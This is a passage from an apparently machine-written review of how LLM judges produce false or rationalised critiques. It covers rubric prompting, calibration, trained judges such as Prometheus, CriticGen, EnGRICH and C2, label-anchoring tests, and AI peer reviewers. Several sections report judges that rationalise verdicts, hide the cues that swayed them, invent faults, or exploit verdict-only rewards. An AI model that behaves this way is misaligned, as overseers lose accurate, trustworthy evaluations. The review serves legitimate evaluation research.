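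Calibrating only the model's answer to the overall question barely beat guessing the average, but adding the other eight questions nearly halved the remaining error. This suggests that separate dimensions can supply information the model doesn't use when it gives an overall score. Removing the part of the network that represented the human judges' personal preferences lowered the correlation to 0.198.

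The errors and correlations are hard to reconcile, however. On the synthetic conversations, guessing the average also gave an error of 0.82, and the full system reduced it to 0.396. If both measures came from the same pooled ratings, that reduction would require a correlation of at least 0.87, but Hashemi and colleagues report 0.401. Perhaps they calculated the correlations separately for each human judge. Until that is clear, the direction of the improvement is safer to rely on than its size.

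Calibration can also produce a score for a dimension that doesn't reflect the judge's answer about that dimension. When GPT-3.5 judged redundancy, its answers correlated with human ratings at only 0.03. LLM-Rubric's calibration network raised this to 0.279 by using the answers to all nine questions. The calibrated redundancy score may therefore depend largely on what the model said about other qualities, and an explanation of its redundancy answer wouldn't account for that score. LLM-Rubric doesn't produce critiques, so it provides no evidence about whether they would be true.

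### ExecRubrics: turning the rubric into a program

A program that can check quotations and add up scores might also be able to do the whole evaluation. In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) had language models translate written rubrics into Python programs. The model translates each rubric once, and the program then scores every output without a judge. The same text always gets the same score, and anyone can read the code to see why.

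The researchers tested nine types of program on choosing the better of two texts. Three types came from each of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Dataset | Written rubric with a Qwen3-30B judge | Best program | GPT-5.5 without a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 52% | 53% | 64% |
| ArgQuality (arguments) | 76% | 91% | 90% |
| HelpSteer (general answers) | 62% | 75% | 79% |

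The programs were also fast, and one set ran 192 times as fast as the Qwen judge on average. But the table overstates their performance because it reports the best of nine results for each dataset, and ArgQuality had only 94 test examples. The written rubric might also have done better with another judge. When Qwen3-14B scored the ArgQuality criteria from 1 to 10, it chose the better argument 90.4% of the time, almost as often as the programs did.

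Claude's program for HealthBench has a function called "score_accuracy", but it mostly searches for words and phrases, so a false statement in cautious language could score well. An answer gains points for avoiding expressions such as "guaranteed to" and "100% effective". It gains two more if it avoids a short list of "hallucination signals", including "studies have proven".

The programs also give reasons for their scores, and these can be false. The HealthBench program looks for contradictions by searching for pairs of opposites. If an answer says that a drug is safe for adults but dangerous for infants, the program can report "possible tension" because it found both "safe" and "dangerous". The program produces this hallucinated critique without calling a language model, but a developer can at least find and fix the faulty rule.

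A program would work better on the numbers in the library summary. It could find "1962", "40,000" and "£120,000", compare them with the notice, and report any differences without inventing an error in the year. "Open daily" is harder to check, because a program that searched only for "Monday" would report that the opening days were missing, when the summary actually states them incorrectly.

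## Training judges to write rubric-based critiques

Unlike prompts, quotation checks and calibration, training changes the judge model itself. Developers can give the model example critiques to imitate or reward it for good ones.

### Prometheus

*Prometheus* was an early open model built to apply custom rubrics. The input in each training example was an instruction, a response, a rubric and a reference answer that would earn a 5. The output was feedback followed by a score. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics, which GPT-4 expanded to 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20,000 instructions and 100,000 responses with feedback, divided equally among the five scores. The researchers trained Llama-2-Chat on these examples.

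The prompt gave GPT-4 a score, and GPT-4 wrote a response to earn that score and feedback to match. When GPT-4 later scored similar responses without being told the intended scores, its scores had a correlation of only about 0.74 with the intended ones. Some of the training feedback therefore probably justified a score that the response didn't deserve.

Learning to write feedback improved the scores. Scores from the smaller version of the model had a correlation of 0.86 with the intended scores, compared with 0.67 for a version trained on scores alone. Crowd workers preferred the feedback from *Prometheus* to GPT-4's in 58.6% of comparisons. When they rejected it, the reason they chose most often was that it was "overly critical". None of the six reasons they could choose from was that the feedback contained a false statement, so "overly critical" could cover both harsh judgments and invented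 flaws.

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) added pairwise comparison in *Prometheus 2*. They paired existing responses and had GPT-4 write new feedback on the differences. They trained one model to score and another to compare, then merged the two models' weights. Correlation with human scores on one benchmark rose from 0.449 for the older 13-billion-parameter model to 0.545 for a new 7-billion-parameter model. Part of this gain may come from a better starting model, since the untrained versions scored 0.263 and 0.377, respectively.

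### CriticGen

*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same basic approach on a larger scale, for answers to reasoning problems. One model writes a rubric for each answer. A second model takes one rubric item at a time and produces a score from 0 to 5, a reason, a suggested edit and a rewritten answer, in that order. A suggested edit might be to add a step before the conclusion that rules out negative values.

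GPT-5 wrote the rubrics, scores, reasons, edits and rewrites for about 1.2 million examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged the same answers, and the researchers kept an example only if all three models gave the same score, even if their reasons differed.

To measure the quality of a reason, Du and colleagues split it into small units of meaning and compare them with the units in GPT-5's reason:

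precision = average, over the new reason's units, of the highest similarity to any GPT-5 unit

recall = average, over GPT-5's units, of the highest similarity to any new unit

This differs from the share of claims that are true, because nobody checks the units against the answer. "It gives the wrong opening year" could get a fairly high similarity score against "It gives the right opening year".

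The table shows the results before and after training. Score correlation is the correlation with the reference scores.

| Starting model | Score correlation | Reason precision | Reason recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.636 → 0.952 | 0.667 → 0.715 | 0.519 → 0.719 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.757 → 0.941 | 0.664 → 0.748 | 0.593 → 0.756 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.834 → 0.956 | 0.677 → 0.755 | 0.609 → 0.759 |

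Precision improved the least, by 0.05 to 0.08. The trained models covered much more of what GPT-5 had written, but the points they made were only a little closer to GPT-5's. Precision also seems to have little to do with scoring skill. Across the seven untrained open models in the study, score correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.83, while precision stayed between 0.65 and 0.69.

The gain in score agreement also mostly shows that the trained models learned this dataset's labels. They matched the reference scores more closely than GPT-5, which originally wrote those scores and reached only 0.921. On Feedback Bench, a test set from the *Prometheus* project, Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.752 before training and 0.756 after. Du and colleagues don't report the quality of its reasons on that test set.

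The reason and the suggested edit appear to help with rewriting. According to a GPT-5 checker, the version built on Qwen3.5-4B improved 73.5% of answers. Training it without reasons lowered this to 60.5%, without suggested edits to 61.6%, and without either to 62.4%. Omitting the reasons barely affected the scores, which is unsurprising because the model writes the score first.

### Why rewarding the verdict is not enough

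Imitation requires example critiques, which are expensive if people write them. Reinforcement learning does not require them. The judge writes several critiques of the same material, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. For pairwise judges, the usual reward is 1 for choosing the answer that people preferred and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a judge writes eight critiques, and each earns a reward of 1 for a right verdict or 0 for a wrong one. Six reach the right verdict, but three of those six contain an invented flaw. The average reward is 0.75, so all six are 0.25 above average, and training reinforces the three with invented flaws as much as the three sound ones. If all eight reach the right verdict, they all get the same reward, so training can't favour the sound ones.

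Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often a correct verdict comes with a flawed critique. The figure was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small model trained as a judge. The mismatch was rare in mathematics problems, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer, whereas a judge choosing between two answers will be right half the time by guessing.

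"Flawed" here means that the critique didn't sufficiently match the main arguments in a human critique, so the label covers missed points as well as false statements. In one of the paper's examples, a judge prefers the better of two answers about the French Revolution because of its structure, and falsely adds that both are factually correct. The human critic had preferred the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

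More possible scores don't remove the problem. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a judge reads a mathematical proof, lists its faults and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. The original reward was

reward = 1 − |judge's score − expert's score|

provided that the reply had the right format. A judge could therefore earn full reward for a flawed proof while listing faults that didn't exist.

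Shao and colleagues had mathematicians rate the judge's analyses, then trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the judge's original reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score received no reward if its analysis was rated zero. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same.

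This is good evidence that a reward for content can improve a critique without improving the verdict. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the final ratings, so part of the increase could come from the judge learning to write critiques that the meta-verifier rates highly.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) rewards a judge of proofs according to how well its reported faults match an expert's. An exact match earns 1, a poor match earns 0.5, and only a wrong verdict earns 0. The checker is also instructed not to count faults reported after the first fatal error as false. The reward therefore does little to discourage a judge that finds the fatal error from inventing more faults.

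An untrained checker may not be reliable enough to provide a reward. Wang and colleagues tested several on a small sample of 49 critiques that they had labelled as correct or incorrect. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 73% correctly on its own, and 92% when it compared their main arguments with those in a human critique. The same comparison raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 49% to 86%.

They also found that rewarding recall alone encourages reward hacking, or earning a high reward without doing the task well. A judge could presumably do this by listing every point it can think of. They instead use F1, which also accounts for precision.

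### EnGRICH

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, turn human critiques into rubrics that can also supervise examples without a human critique. Their training set has 60,000 pairs of answers with a preferred answer marked, but only 12,000 come with human critiques. Training works as follows:

1. Qwen3.7-Max, a large language model, turns each human critique into a short list of keypoints about the two answers. For example, a keypoint might state that one answer gets a multiplication wrong.
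2. A rubric generator learns to write such keypoints from the task and the two answers, without seeing the human critique.
3. A verifier learns to compare a critique with the keypoints. It marks each one as matched, missing or incorrect.
4. The judge writes eight critiques with verdicts for each pair, and the verifier's marks determine part of the reward.
5. If all eight verdicts are wrong, the judge revises one critique using the keypoints and marks. The prompt doesn't reveal the right verdict. If the revision reaches it, the new critique replaces the old one in training.
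6. The rubric generator continues to learn. It earns more when its keypoints rank critiques with correct verdicts above the others. Where a human critique exists, the ranking should also match the one from the human keypoints.

After training, the judge works alone.

With m keypoints matched, u missing and e incorrect, the score for a critique is

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

An incorrect keypoint lowers Keypoint-F1 more than a missing one because it reduces both precision and recall. The full reward is −1 for an invalid format, 0 for a wrong verdict, and 1 + 0.5 × Keypoint-F1 for a correct verdict.

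EnGRICH compares two answers, but the library critique can illustrate the score. Suppose the keypoints are that "open daily" is wrong and that the month is missing. The critique matches the first and misses the second, so its Keypoint-F1 is 2/3, or 0.67. Its false claims about the opening year and repair cost don't change the score because neither the year nor the cost is a keypoint. If the rubric also had a keypoint stating that the opening year is correct, the verifier would mark that keypoint incorrect and the score would fall to 2/5, or 0.4.

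Keypoint-F1 therefore penalises a false claim only if it contradicts something in the rubric. This is a serious gap if the aim is to reduce invented flaws. A rubric could narrow it by including keypoints about what the output gets right.

Li and colleagues test the finished judge with measures that account for extra claims. In the table below, "overlap" is an F1 score out of 100 that compares all the claims in the judge's critique with those in a human critique. An "unreliable" critique has an F1 of 0.5 or less, out of 1, on its main arguments. GPT-5.5 did the matching for both measures. Accuracy is the average over seven benchmarks, and the judge is Gemma3-12B.

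| Version | Verdict accuracy | Overlap with human critiques | Correct verdicts with an unreliable critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full EnGRICH | 70.3% | 19.4 | 17.1% |
| Without Keypoint-F1 in the reward | 68.2% | 15.0 | 25.8% |
| Without the revision step | 69.3% | 18.2 | 19.9% |
| Rubric generator stops learning after step 2 | 66.7% | 16.4 | 23.0% |
| Only verdict rewards where no human critique exists | 67.4% | 17.4 | 22.1% |

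Stopping the rubric generator's training reduced verdict accuracy the most, but removing Keypoint-F1 harmed the critiques most. On HelpSteer3, the dataset used for both critique measures, removing Keypoint-F1 lowered verdict accuracy by only one point, from 77.7% to 76.7%, so a developer who looked only at verdicts would have missed most of its benefit. The pattern was similar with Qwen3-4B, where removing Keypoint-F1 raised the share of unreliable critiques from 28.1% to 34.2%.

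The critiques were about as long as those from other trained judges, so greater length doesn't explain the improvement. But even the full system's overlap with human critiques is low. Some unmatched claims may be true points that the human critic left out and others may be false, but the F1 score doesn't distinguish between them.

Li and colleagues also had other models revise answers using the critiques. The gains were larger than with critiques from judges trained by other methods. However, each judge also chose which two answers the revising model received, so better selection could account for part of the difference.

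A revised critique enters training if its verdict is right and its format is valid, even if its reasons have not improved. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that Keypoint-F1 depends on the supplied rubric and the verifier's marks.

### C2: learning when to ignore a rubric

EnGRICH uses rubrics to train the judge, but many judges receive a generated rubric when they evaluate an answer. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) train a judge to decide whether such a rubric will help or mislead it.

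On 300 difficult pairs of answers, a judge based on Qwen3-8B was right about 61% of the time without a rubric. Its accuracy was 74.7% with rubrics GPT-5 rated highly and 49.3% with those GPT-5 rated poorly. GPT-5's ratings depended partly on whether a rubric separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, so some of this difference results from how the rubrics were rated.

To create training examples, Kawabata and Sugawara measure how each rubric changes the judge's margin:

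margin = log(probability of the right verdict) − log(probability of the wrong verdict)

A positive margin means the judge favours the right answer. A rubric counts as helpful if the margin with it is positive and higher than the margin without it, and as misleading if the margin with it is negative and lower. Suppose the judge gives the right verdict a probability of 60% without a rubric. A rubric that raises this to 80% is helpful, one that lowers it to 30% is misleading, and one that lowers it to 55% is neither.

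For each pair of answers, the base model writes 16 rubrics, and training uses only the most helpful and the most misleading. A rubric generator learns from these what to write and what to avoid, and the judge learns to label a rubric "helpful" or "misleading" before giving its verdict. After training, if the judge labels a rubric misleading, it evaluates the answers again without that rubric.

With C2, Qwen3-8B averaged 78.5% accuracy on four benchmarks, compared with 74.7% for a judge trained without rubrics. Rubrics from a model four times as large gave almost the same result. C2 also made the judge much less sensitive to poor rubrics: when their share increased from 10% to 90%, accuracy fell from 76% to 70% with C2 and from 73% to 52% for the ordinary judge. However, Tulu3-8B, a weaker model, sometimes rejected useful rubrics. C2 also used about 2.5 times as many tokens as a single ordinary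 judgment.

C2 could prevent some false or irrelevant criticism by discarding rubrics that would prompt it. But it judges whether a rubric is "helpful" only by the verdict. If the better of two library summaries happened to mention an architect, a rubric requiring that detail could count as helpful even though the notice doesn't name an architect. C2 also doesn't reward true statements in the judge's reasoning, so a judge can still reach a correct verdict with a false critique.

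### When the teacher is a model

If a model writes the reference critiques, the student can learn its mistakes along with its skills. Suppose GPT-5 misreads a library summary and writes that the opening year is wrong. A student that repeats this error gets a higher precision score than one that correctly accepts the year. If the same teacher also writes the test references, repeating the error raises the student's test score too. CriticGen's score filter doesn't prevent this, because it can keep a critique that gives a false reason for a score when all three models accept the score.

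Agreement with a teacher can also overstate an improvement. Let q be the share of a student's claims that match the teacher's, t the share of those matching claims that are true, and v the share of the student's other claims that are true. The student's true precision is

p = q × t + (1 − q) × v

Suppose t is 0.9 and v is 0.6. If training raises q by eight points, from 0.68 to 0.76, true precision rises by only 2.4 points, from 0.804 to 0.828. If the student's other claims were already as accurate as the matching ones, true precision wouldn't rise at all.

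Human critiques reduce this problem but don't remove it. EnGRICH starts with human critiques, but a language model converts them into keypoints, a trained generator writes the keypoints for the other 48,000 pairs, and another language model evaluates the results. The human critiques may also be incomplete.

*Prometheus*, CriticGen, EnGRICH and C2 don't report how many claims in a judge's critiques are true or false before and after training, so their results can't show how much training reduces critique hallucination. The safest test would have the judge critique outputs not used in training, both before and after it is trained, and have people check each claim against the source. Including outputs with planted errors would also help.

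## Controlled comparisons of free-form, criteria-based and evidence-first judging

Prompts are easier to compare than training methods because only the judge model's instructions need to change. Tapwal and colleagues ran the most direct comparison in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, which also supplied the causal definition of rationalisation. They showed judges pairs of summaries, changed a label that carries no information about quality, and checked whether the verdict and the explanation changed with it.

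### The experiment

The source documents were 500 to 1,200 tokens long and covered business, literature, mathematics, science and technology. In most of the tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, so neither should have been clearly better. The judges saw the pairs under five conditions:

- no labels
- labels saying that a language model wrote the first summary and an older program, which picks sentences out of the source, produced the second
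- the same labels swapped
- a meaningless badge that looks credible
- swapped labels first, then the original ones, to see whether the judge changes its verdict.

The paper calls the original labels "true", although on these pairs a language model wrote both summaries.

The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, Zephyr and Mistral. Each used three protocols. In the free-form protocol, the judge chose the better summary overall and explained why, in two to four sentences. The criteria-guided prompt added an instruction to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.

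The third protocol is Proof-Before-Preference, which introduces evidence locking:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary under the same four criteria and supports every note with a quotation or an exact reference. It may not give a verdict yet.
2. The notes are now final. Using only these notes, the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
3. The summary with the higher total wins, and the judge justifies the result in one sentence that refers only to the notes.

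Suppose one summary says that the library "opened in 1962", and another says that it "opened in 1962, the year in which it first opened". A free-form judge might call the second more detailed. Under evidence locking, the judge would quote the same date from both summaries in its notes on completeness, so it would have little evidence that the second was more detailed. It could still count the repeated date as an extra detail, so evidence locking makes the mistake harder to make but doesn't rule it out.

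### What happened to the verdicts

Each judge gave about 1,000 verdicts in each condition. The table shows how many were ties, as a range across the five judges:

| Protocol | No labels | Original labels | Swapped labels | Meaningless badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Criteria-guided | 710–840 | 76–215 | 71–210 | 95–240 |
| Evidence-first | 824–937 | 825–925 | 823–923 | 816–928 |

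Ties were usually the right answer. Two people compared 100 of the pairs without labels and called 94 and 92 of them ties.

The criteria-guided judges recognised most of the ties until they saw labels. Gemma, for example, called 840 pairs ties without labels but only 215 with the original labels, when it chose the summary labelled as a language model's in 680 cases. With evidence locking, the number of ties it called barely changed, from 937 to 925. This is the strongest result in the study because both protocols allowed ties and used the same criteria.

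The free-form results are harder to interpret. The printed prompt allows a tie, but the paper says the free-form judge had to choose one summary. When a judge must choose between two equally good summaries, even a slight preference for a label can decide every case. Three of the five free-form judges chose the summary labelled as a language model's all 1,000 times, but the label might not have outweighed a real difference in quality.

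Tapwal and colleagues also padded one summary with redundant text, or rewrote it in a more confident tone, without changing the facts. They then measured how many explanations showed that the change had swayed the judge, for instance by describing the extra length as detail.

| Measure | Free-form | Criteria-guided | Evidence-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed after the labels were corrected | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
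| Increase in verdicts for the padded summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Explanations that followed the padding | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |
| Explanations that followed the confident tone | 48–67% | 50–70% | 18–26% |

Judges did worse with named criteria than without them when the answers were padded. When the answers had a confident tone, naming the criteria made little difference to the judges' explanations but made their verdicts more vulnerable to that tone.

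### Why criteria can make rationalisation worse

Named dimensions let a judge justify a preference it already has. A judge that favors longer summaries can call them more complete, and one that favors a confident tone can call it more fluent. A free-form judge has to produce its own justification. Tapwal and colleagues suggest something similar about tone, but they didn't test it. They could have removed completeness from the prompt and checked whether padding still had the same effect.

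Naming several dimensions doesn't prevent a halo effect, in which judges score the dimensions alike. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that this tendency was strong in creative writing, where the rubrics were holistic, and weaker in role-playing tasks, where the rubric specified deductions for particular faults. "Completeness" on its own is therefore probably a weak restraint, while a specific question such as "does it give the month the repair ended?" leaves less room for a general impression to affect the score.

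Evidence locking restricts what the judge can say in its justification. But Proof-Before-Preference differs from the criteria-guided protocol in several other ways. It requires a score on each criterion, calculates the verdict from those scores, and limits the justification to one sentence, which leaves less room to follow a cue. So the study can't show how much of the improvement comes from the quotations.

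The poor result also provides little evidence about scoring dimensions separately. The method section describes the criteria-guided judge as scoring each criterion, but the printed prompt only has it consider the criteria and pick a winner. If the judges used that prompt, the result is evidence about the effect of naming criteria in the prompt.

### How far to trust the numbers

A judge that called every pair a tie would do very well here, because it would never change its verdict after a label changed and would usually agree with the human annotators on these pairs. These results therefore don't show whether an evidence-first judge can still recognise a better summary. In a separate test, judges preferred language-model summaries to those from the older programs at least 97% of the time, but Tapwal and colleagues don't break that result down by protocol, so it doesn't show this either.

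Their main measure of label influence also exaggerates small changes. It is

anchoring = L / (L + O + T)

where L is the increase in verdicts for the summary the label favours, O is the increase for the other summary, and T is the increase in ties. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) With evidence locking, Qwen's verdicts for the favoured summary rose from 58 to 68, and those for the other summary rose from 57 to 60. Its anchoring is 10/13, or 0.77. For Gemma with named criteria, the increases were 583 and 42, which gives 0.93. The two values look fairly close, although the label attracted 58 times as many extra verdicts in Gemma's case. A single extra verdict could produce an anchoring score of almost 1.

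The results for swapped labels are inconsistent. A judge that follows labels should switch to the other summary when the labels are swapped. The paper's main text reports almost no anchoring for free-form judges in this condition, but according to its appendix they were strongly anchored. The tables show Mistral choosing "summary 1" all 1,000 times under both the original and the swapped labels. The "1" in the tables may mean whichever summary carried the language-model label. That would also fit the revision test, where Mistral changed 76% of its free-form verdicts when the labels moved back. If so, the near-zero anchoring scores for free-form judges are wrong.

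Another measure looks implausible. To see how much an explanation changed while the verdict stayed the same, the paper converts explanations into vectors and calculates

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

It reports distances of 0.75 to 0.81 in the label tests, which require cosine similarities between −0.50 and −0.62. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should rarely be so dissimilar. The padding test gave distances of 0.08 to 0.28, which are much more believable.

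The study has no confidence intervals or repeated runs, but with around 1,000 pairs per condition, the fall from 840 ties to 215 is unlikely to be due to chance. Its judges are small and old, so it is much less certain that frontier judges would behave the same way.

Most importantly, the study is evidence about rationalisation, and nobody counted the false statements in the explanations.

### Larger judges also hide their reasons

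Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran similar label tests on six judges, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. The labels dated each answer to either 1950 or 2025. On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the newer date, but its reasons never mentioned the date. Qwen3-235B shifted by 32 points and mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons. On the creative texts, it shifted by 29 points but mentioned the date in only 5% of its reasons.

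The date can be relevant to a factual answer, since something written in 1950 may be outdated. That justification is weaker for creative writing, where Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points without ever mentioning the date.

Hidden reasons therefore also occur in larger models. But Marioriyad and colleagues used only free-form prompts, so their study can't show whether a rubric or locked evidence would help larger judges.

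Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared prompts on larger models, using the same 400 pairs of chatbot answers for each prompt. One prompt asked for scores from 1 to 5 on five criteria. Another combined those scores with step-by-step reasoning and ran twice, with the answers in both orders. The combined method raised agreement with human preferences by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the five statistically significant gains reported came from the rubric alone. The experiment had enough data to detect differences of about 4 to 5 points, but it measured verdicts and did not check whether the explanations were true.

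### Counting false complaints in scientific reviews

No published study seems to have counted the false claims that one judge makes about the same outputs, first in free-form critiques and then in critiques with a score for each dimension. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, come closest. They had recent models review 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, using three prompts:

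- one sentence asking for a referee report
- 471 words naming four things to check, with brief examples: citations, numbers, mathematics and consistency
- almost 6,000 words on how to check them.

None of the prompts is described as asking for a score on each dimension, so the experiment is about criteria and instructions.

The reviewers saw each paper in its original form and in versions with planted errors. On the originals, a panel of language models decided which complaints were clearly false, with help from software on the numerical and mathematical ones. The table gives the percentage of complaints judged false. Claude Code is a version of Claude that can run programs while it reviews.

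| Reviewer | Astrophysics: free-form | Astrophysics: criteria named | Astrophysics: long instructions | Machine learning: free-form | Machine learning: criteria named | Machine learning: long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0 | 19.3 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 10.9 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.7 | 17.1 | 3.4 | 9.2 | 21.4 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.0 | 27.3 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 21.4 | 22.7 |
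| Claude Code | 7.4 | 16.7 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 12.0 | 6.8 |

Naming the criteria raised the share of false complaints in all eight comparisons, but it also helped the reviewers find real errors. In astrophysics, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% of the planted errors with the free-form prompt and 52.5% with the named criteria. The long instructions raised the detection rate only to 53.3%, but they cut the share of false complaints from 19.3% to 5.2%. Detailed advice on how to check a criterion may therefore matter more for precision than the criterion's name. But on machine-learning papers, the long instructions helped only some of the reviewers.

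Much of the increase came from the subjects the reviews covered. Free-form reviews contained almost no complaints about mathematics or numbers. Prompts that asked about these subjects produced more such complaints, which were the kind the reviewers most often got wrong. Across the stronger systems, the panel judged 30% of mathematical complaints about astrophysics papers false, compared with 3% of general ones.

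Suppose, for example, that 5 of 100 complaints concern mathematics and 95 are general. At those error rates, about 4.4% are false. If there were 50 of each, 16.5% would be false, even though the reviewer is no less reliable on either subject. A fair comparison of prompts should therefore report false claims by subject as well as in total.

On machine-learning papers, the long instructions raised the share of GPT-5.5's complaints that were false from 9.2% to 13.0%. But the number of false complaints fell slightly, from 12 to 9, because GPT-5.5 made 69 complaints instead of 131.

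The main weakness is the panel. Its members agreed only moderately about whether general complaints were false, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.58, compared with at least 0.90 for whether a review had found a planted error. Zubeldia and colleagues had a person check the planted-error decisions for one paper, and the person agreed with the panel 96.2% of the time. They did not have a person check the decisions about false complaints. A checker from the team's own reviewing system assessed the mathematical complaints, which account for half of the false ones.

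### More checks, more wrongly failed answers

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, provide cleaner evidence about verdicts. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge the same outputs with no criteria and then with 3, 6 or 10 general checks. An output passed only if it passed every check. Human annotators had already decided whether each answer was faithful to its source and each summary was consistent with its conversation.

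| Prompt | Faithful answers passed | Hallucinated answers caught | Consistent summaries passed | Inconsistent summaries caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 80.6% | 88.1% | 91.1% | 76.0% |
| 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% | 86.3% | 77.4% |
| 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% | 76.7% | 83.6% |

With ten checks, the judge caught about 7 percentage points more of the hallucinated answers than it did with no checks, but it passed only about half as many faithful ones. Small errors add up when an output must pass every check. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good outputs, and their errors are independent, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of good outputs pass.

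When the judge received the same ten checks in one paragraph and gave a single verdict, 75.0% of faithful answers passed. Naming the criteria therefore lowered the pass rate by about 6 percentage points, and answering them separately under the strict rule lowered it by another 34. A developer could keep the separate answers but relax the rule. In another task, allowing one failed check raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%.

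A judge can wrongly fail an answer without making a false statement. On one check, which forbade conclusions beyond what the source directly supports, the judge failed 21 or 22 of 40 faithful answers. Some of those answers probably contained small inferences that the annotators considered acceptable, so the judge's "no" could be true under the rubric and still lead to an unfair verdict. Asgari and colleagues didn't count claims in critiques, so their results can't separate such cases from invented faults.

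### Filtering critiques with statistical tests

An earlier approach, from 2024, lets the judge make doubtful criticisms and then tests them. Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, applied it to scientific models, meaning equations or programs that describe how data arise. It works like this:

1. GPT-4 Turbo reads a description of the data and the scientific model, and proposes features of the data that the model might get wrong.
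2. It writes a short program to measure each feature.
3. The system runs the program on the real data and on many datasets simulated from the model.
4. If the real value would be very unusual among the simulated ones, the criticism survives.
5. A language model explains the surviving criticism in words.

Testing many criticisms makes at least one false positive more likely. With 24 independent tests and a 5% threshold, the chance is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. CriticAL uses the Bonferroni correction, which in effect divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each test then needs a p-value of about 0.2% or less, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%.

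In one experiment, the researchers generated data in which indoor radon levels depended on uranium and on the floor of the house where radon was measured. The model under review left out the floor. CriticAL wrote 20 critiques and kept five. Four were right that radon varied by floor, and the fifth was right that the model got the range wrong but didn't identify the cause. An ordinary GPT-4 critic gave general advice instead. When another model followed that advice, it often added every available variable, including irrelevant ones such as soil.

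Li and colleagues then ran CriticAL on data that matched the model, where any significant criticism would be false. The false-positive rate closely followed the chosen threshold, which is stronger control over false claims than any rubric in the other studies provides. But they compared CriticAL only with fixed tests of the mean and variance in this part, so the results don't show whether it produces fewer false positives than the ordinary critic.

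The filter also tests only the program's result, so a language model could still misdescribe a real discrepancy or suggest the wrong cause when it writes the critique. The method needs a model that can simulate data, which a library summary doesn't have. For summaries, the nearest equivalent is a program that checks a claimed error in a date or number before the claim enters the critique.

### An experiment that would separate the components

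A better experiment would give the same judge the same outputs under several prompts, and change one component at a time:

| Prompt | Criteria named? | Score for each dimension? | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | None |
| B | No | No | Before the verdict |
| C | Yes | No | None |
| D | Yes | No | Before the verdict |
| E | Yes | Yes, in one call | None |
| F | Yes | Yes, in one call | Before the scores |
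| G | Yes | Yes, in one call | After the scores |
| H | Yes | Yes, in separate calls | None |

Comparing A with C would measure the effect of naming criteria, and comparing C with E would measure the effect of scoring them. Comparing E with F would test whether quotations help, and comparing F with G would test whether they have to come first. Comparing E with H would measure the effect of separate calls. B and D are needed to check whether quotations help just as much without scores, which would make the scores unnecessary. Calibration doesn't need its own prompt because it changes only the scores.

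Under every prompt, the judge should end with a critique that states only faults and has the same maximum length. A second run without the limit would show how each prompt affects critique length in normal use. The judged outputs should include both sound summaries and ones with known errors. Some should come in pairs where one summary is clearly better, so that a judge can't succeed by calling everything a tie. Swapping labels on some pairs would also test for rationalisation.

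The researchers should then split the critiques into single claims, as *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) does with medical systems' explanations. That study calculates the share of faulty claims in each explanation and averages the shares, which can be misleading when lengths differ. If one critique contains only one claim, which is false, and another contains nine claims, all true, the average share is 50%, but only 10% of all the claims are false. The researchers should report both percentages and the number of false claims per critique.

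People should check the claims without knowing which prompt produced them. They could follow the method in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), where 45 scientists assessed each review item for correctness and then, if it was correct, for significance. This separates false criticism from trivial criticism. However, the scientists were instructed to mark an item "not correct" if they had even slight doubt or if it was unclear. A study of hallucination would need a separate label for claims that the checker can't decide.

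The work would be substantial. To detect a fall in false claims from 20% to 15%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, the number of claims needed for each prompt is roughly

n = 7.84 × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85] / 0.05²

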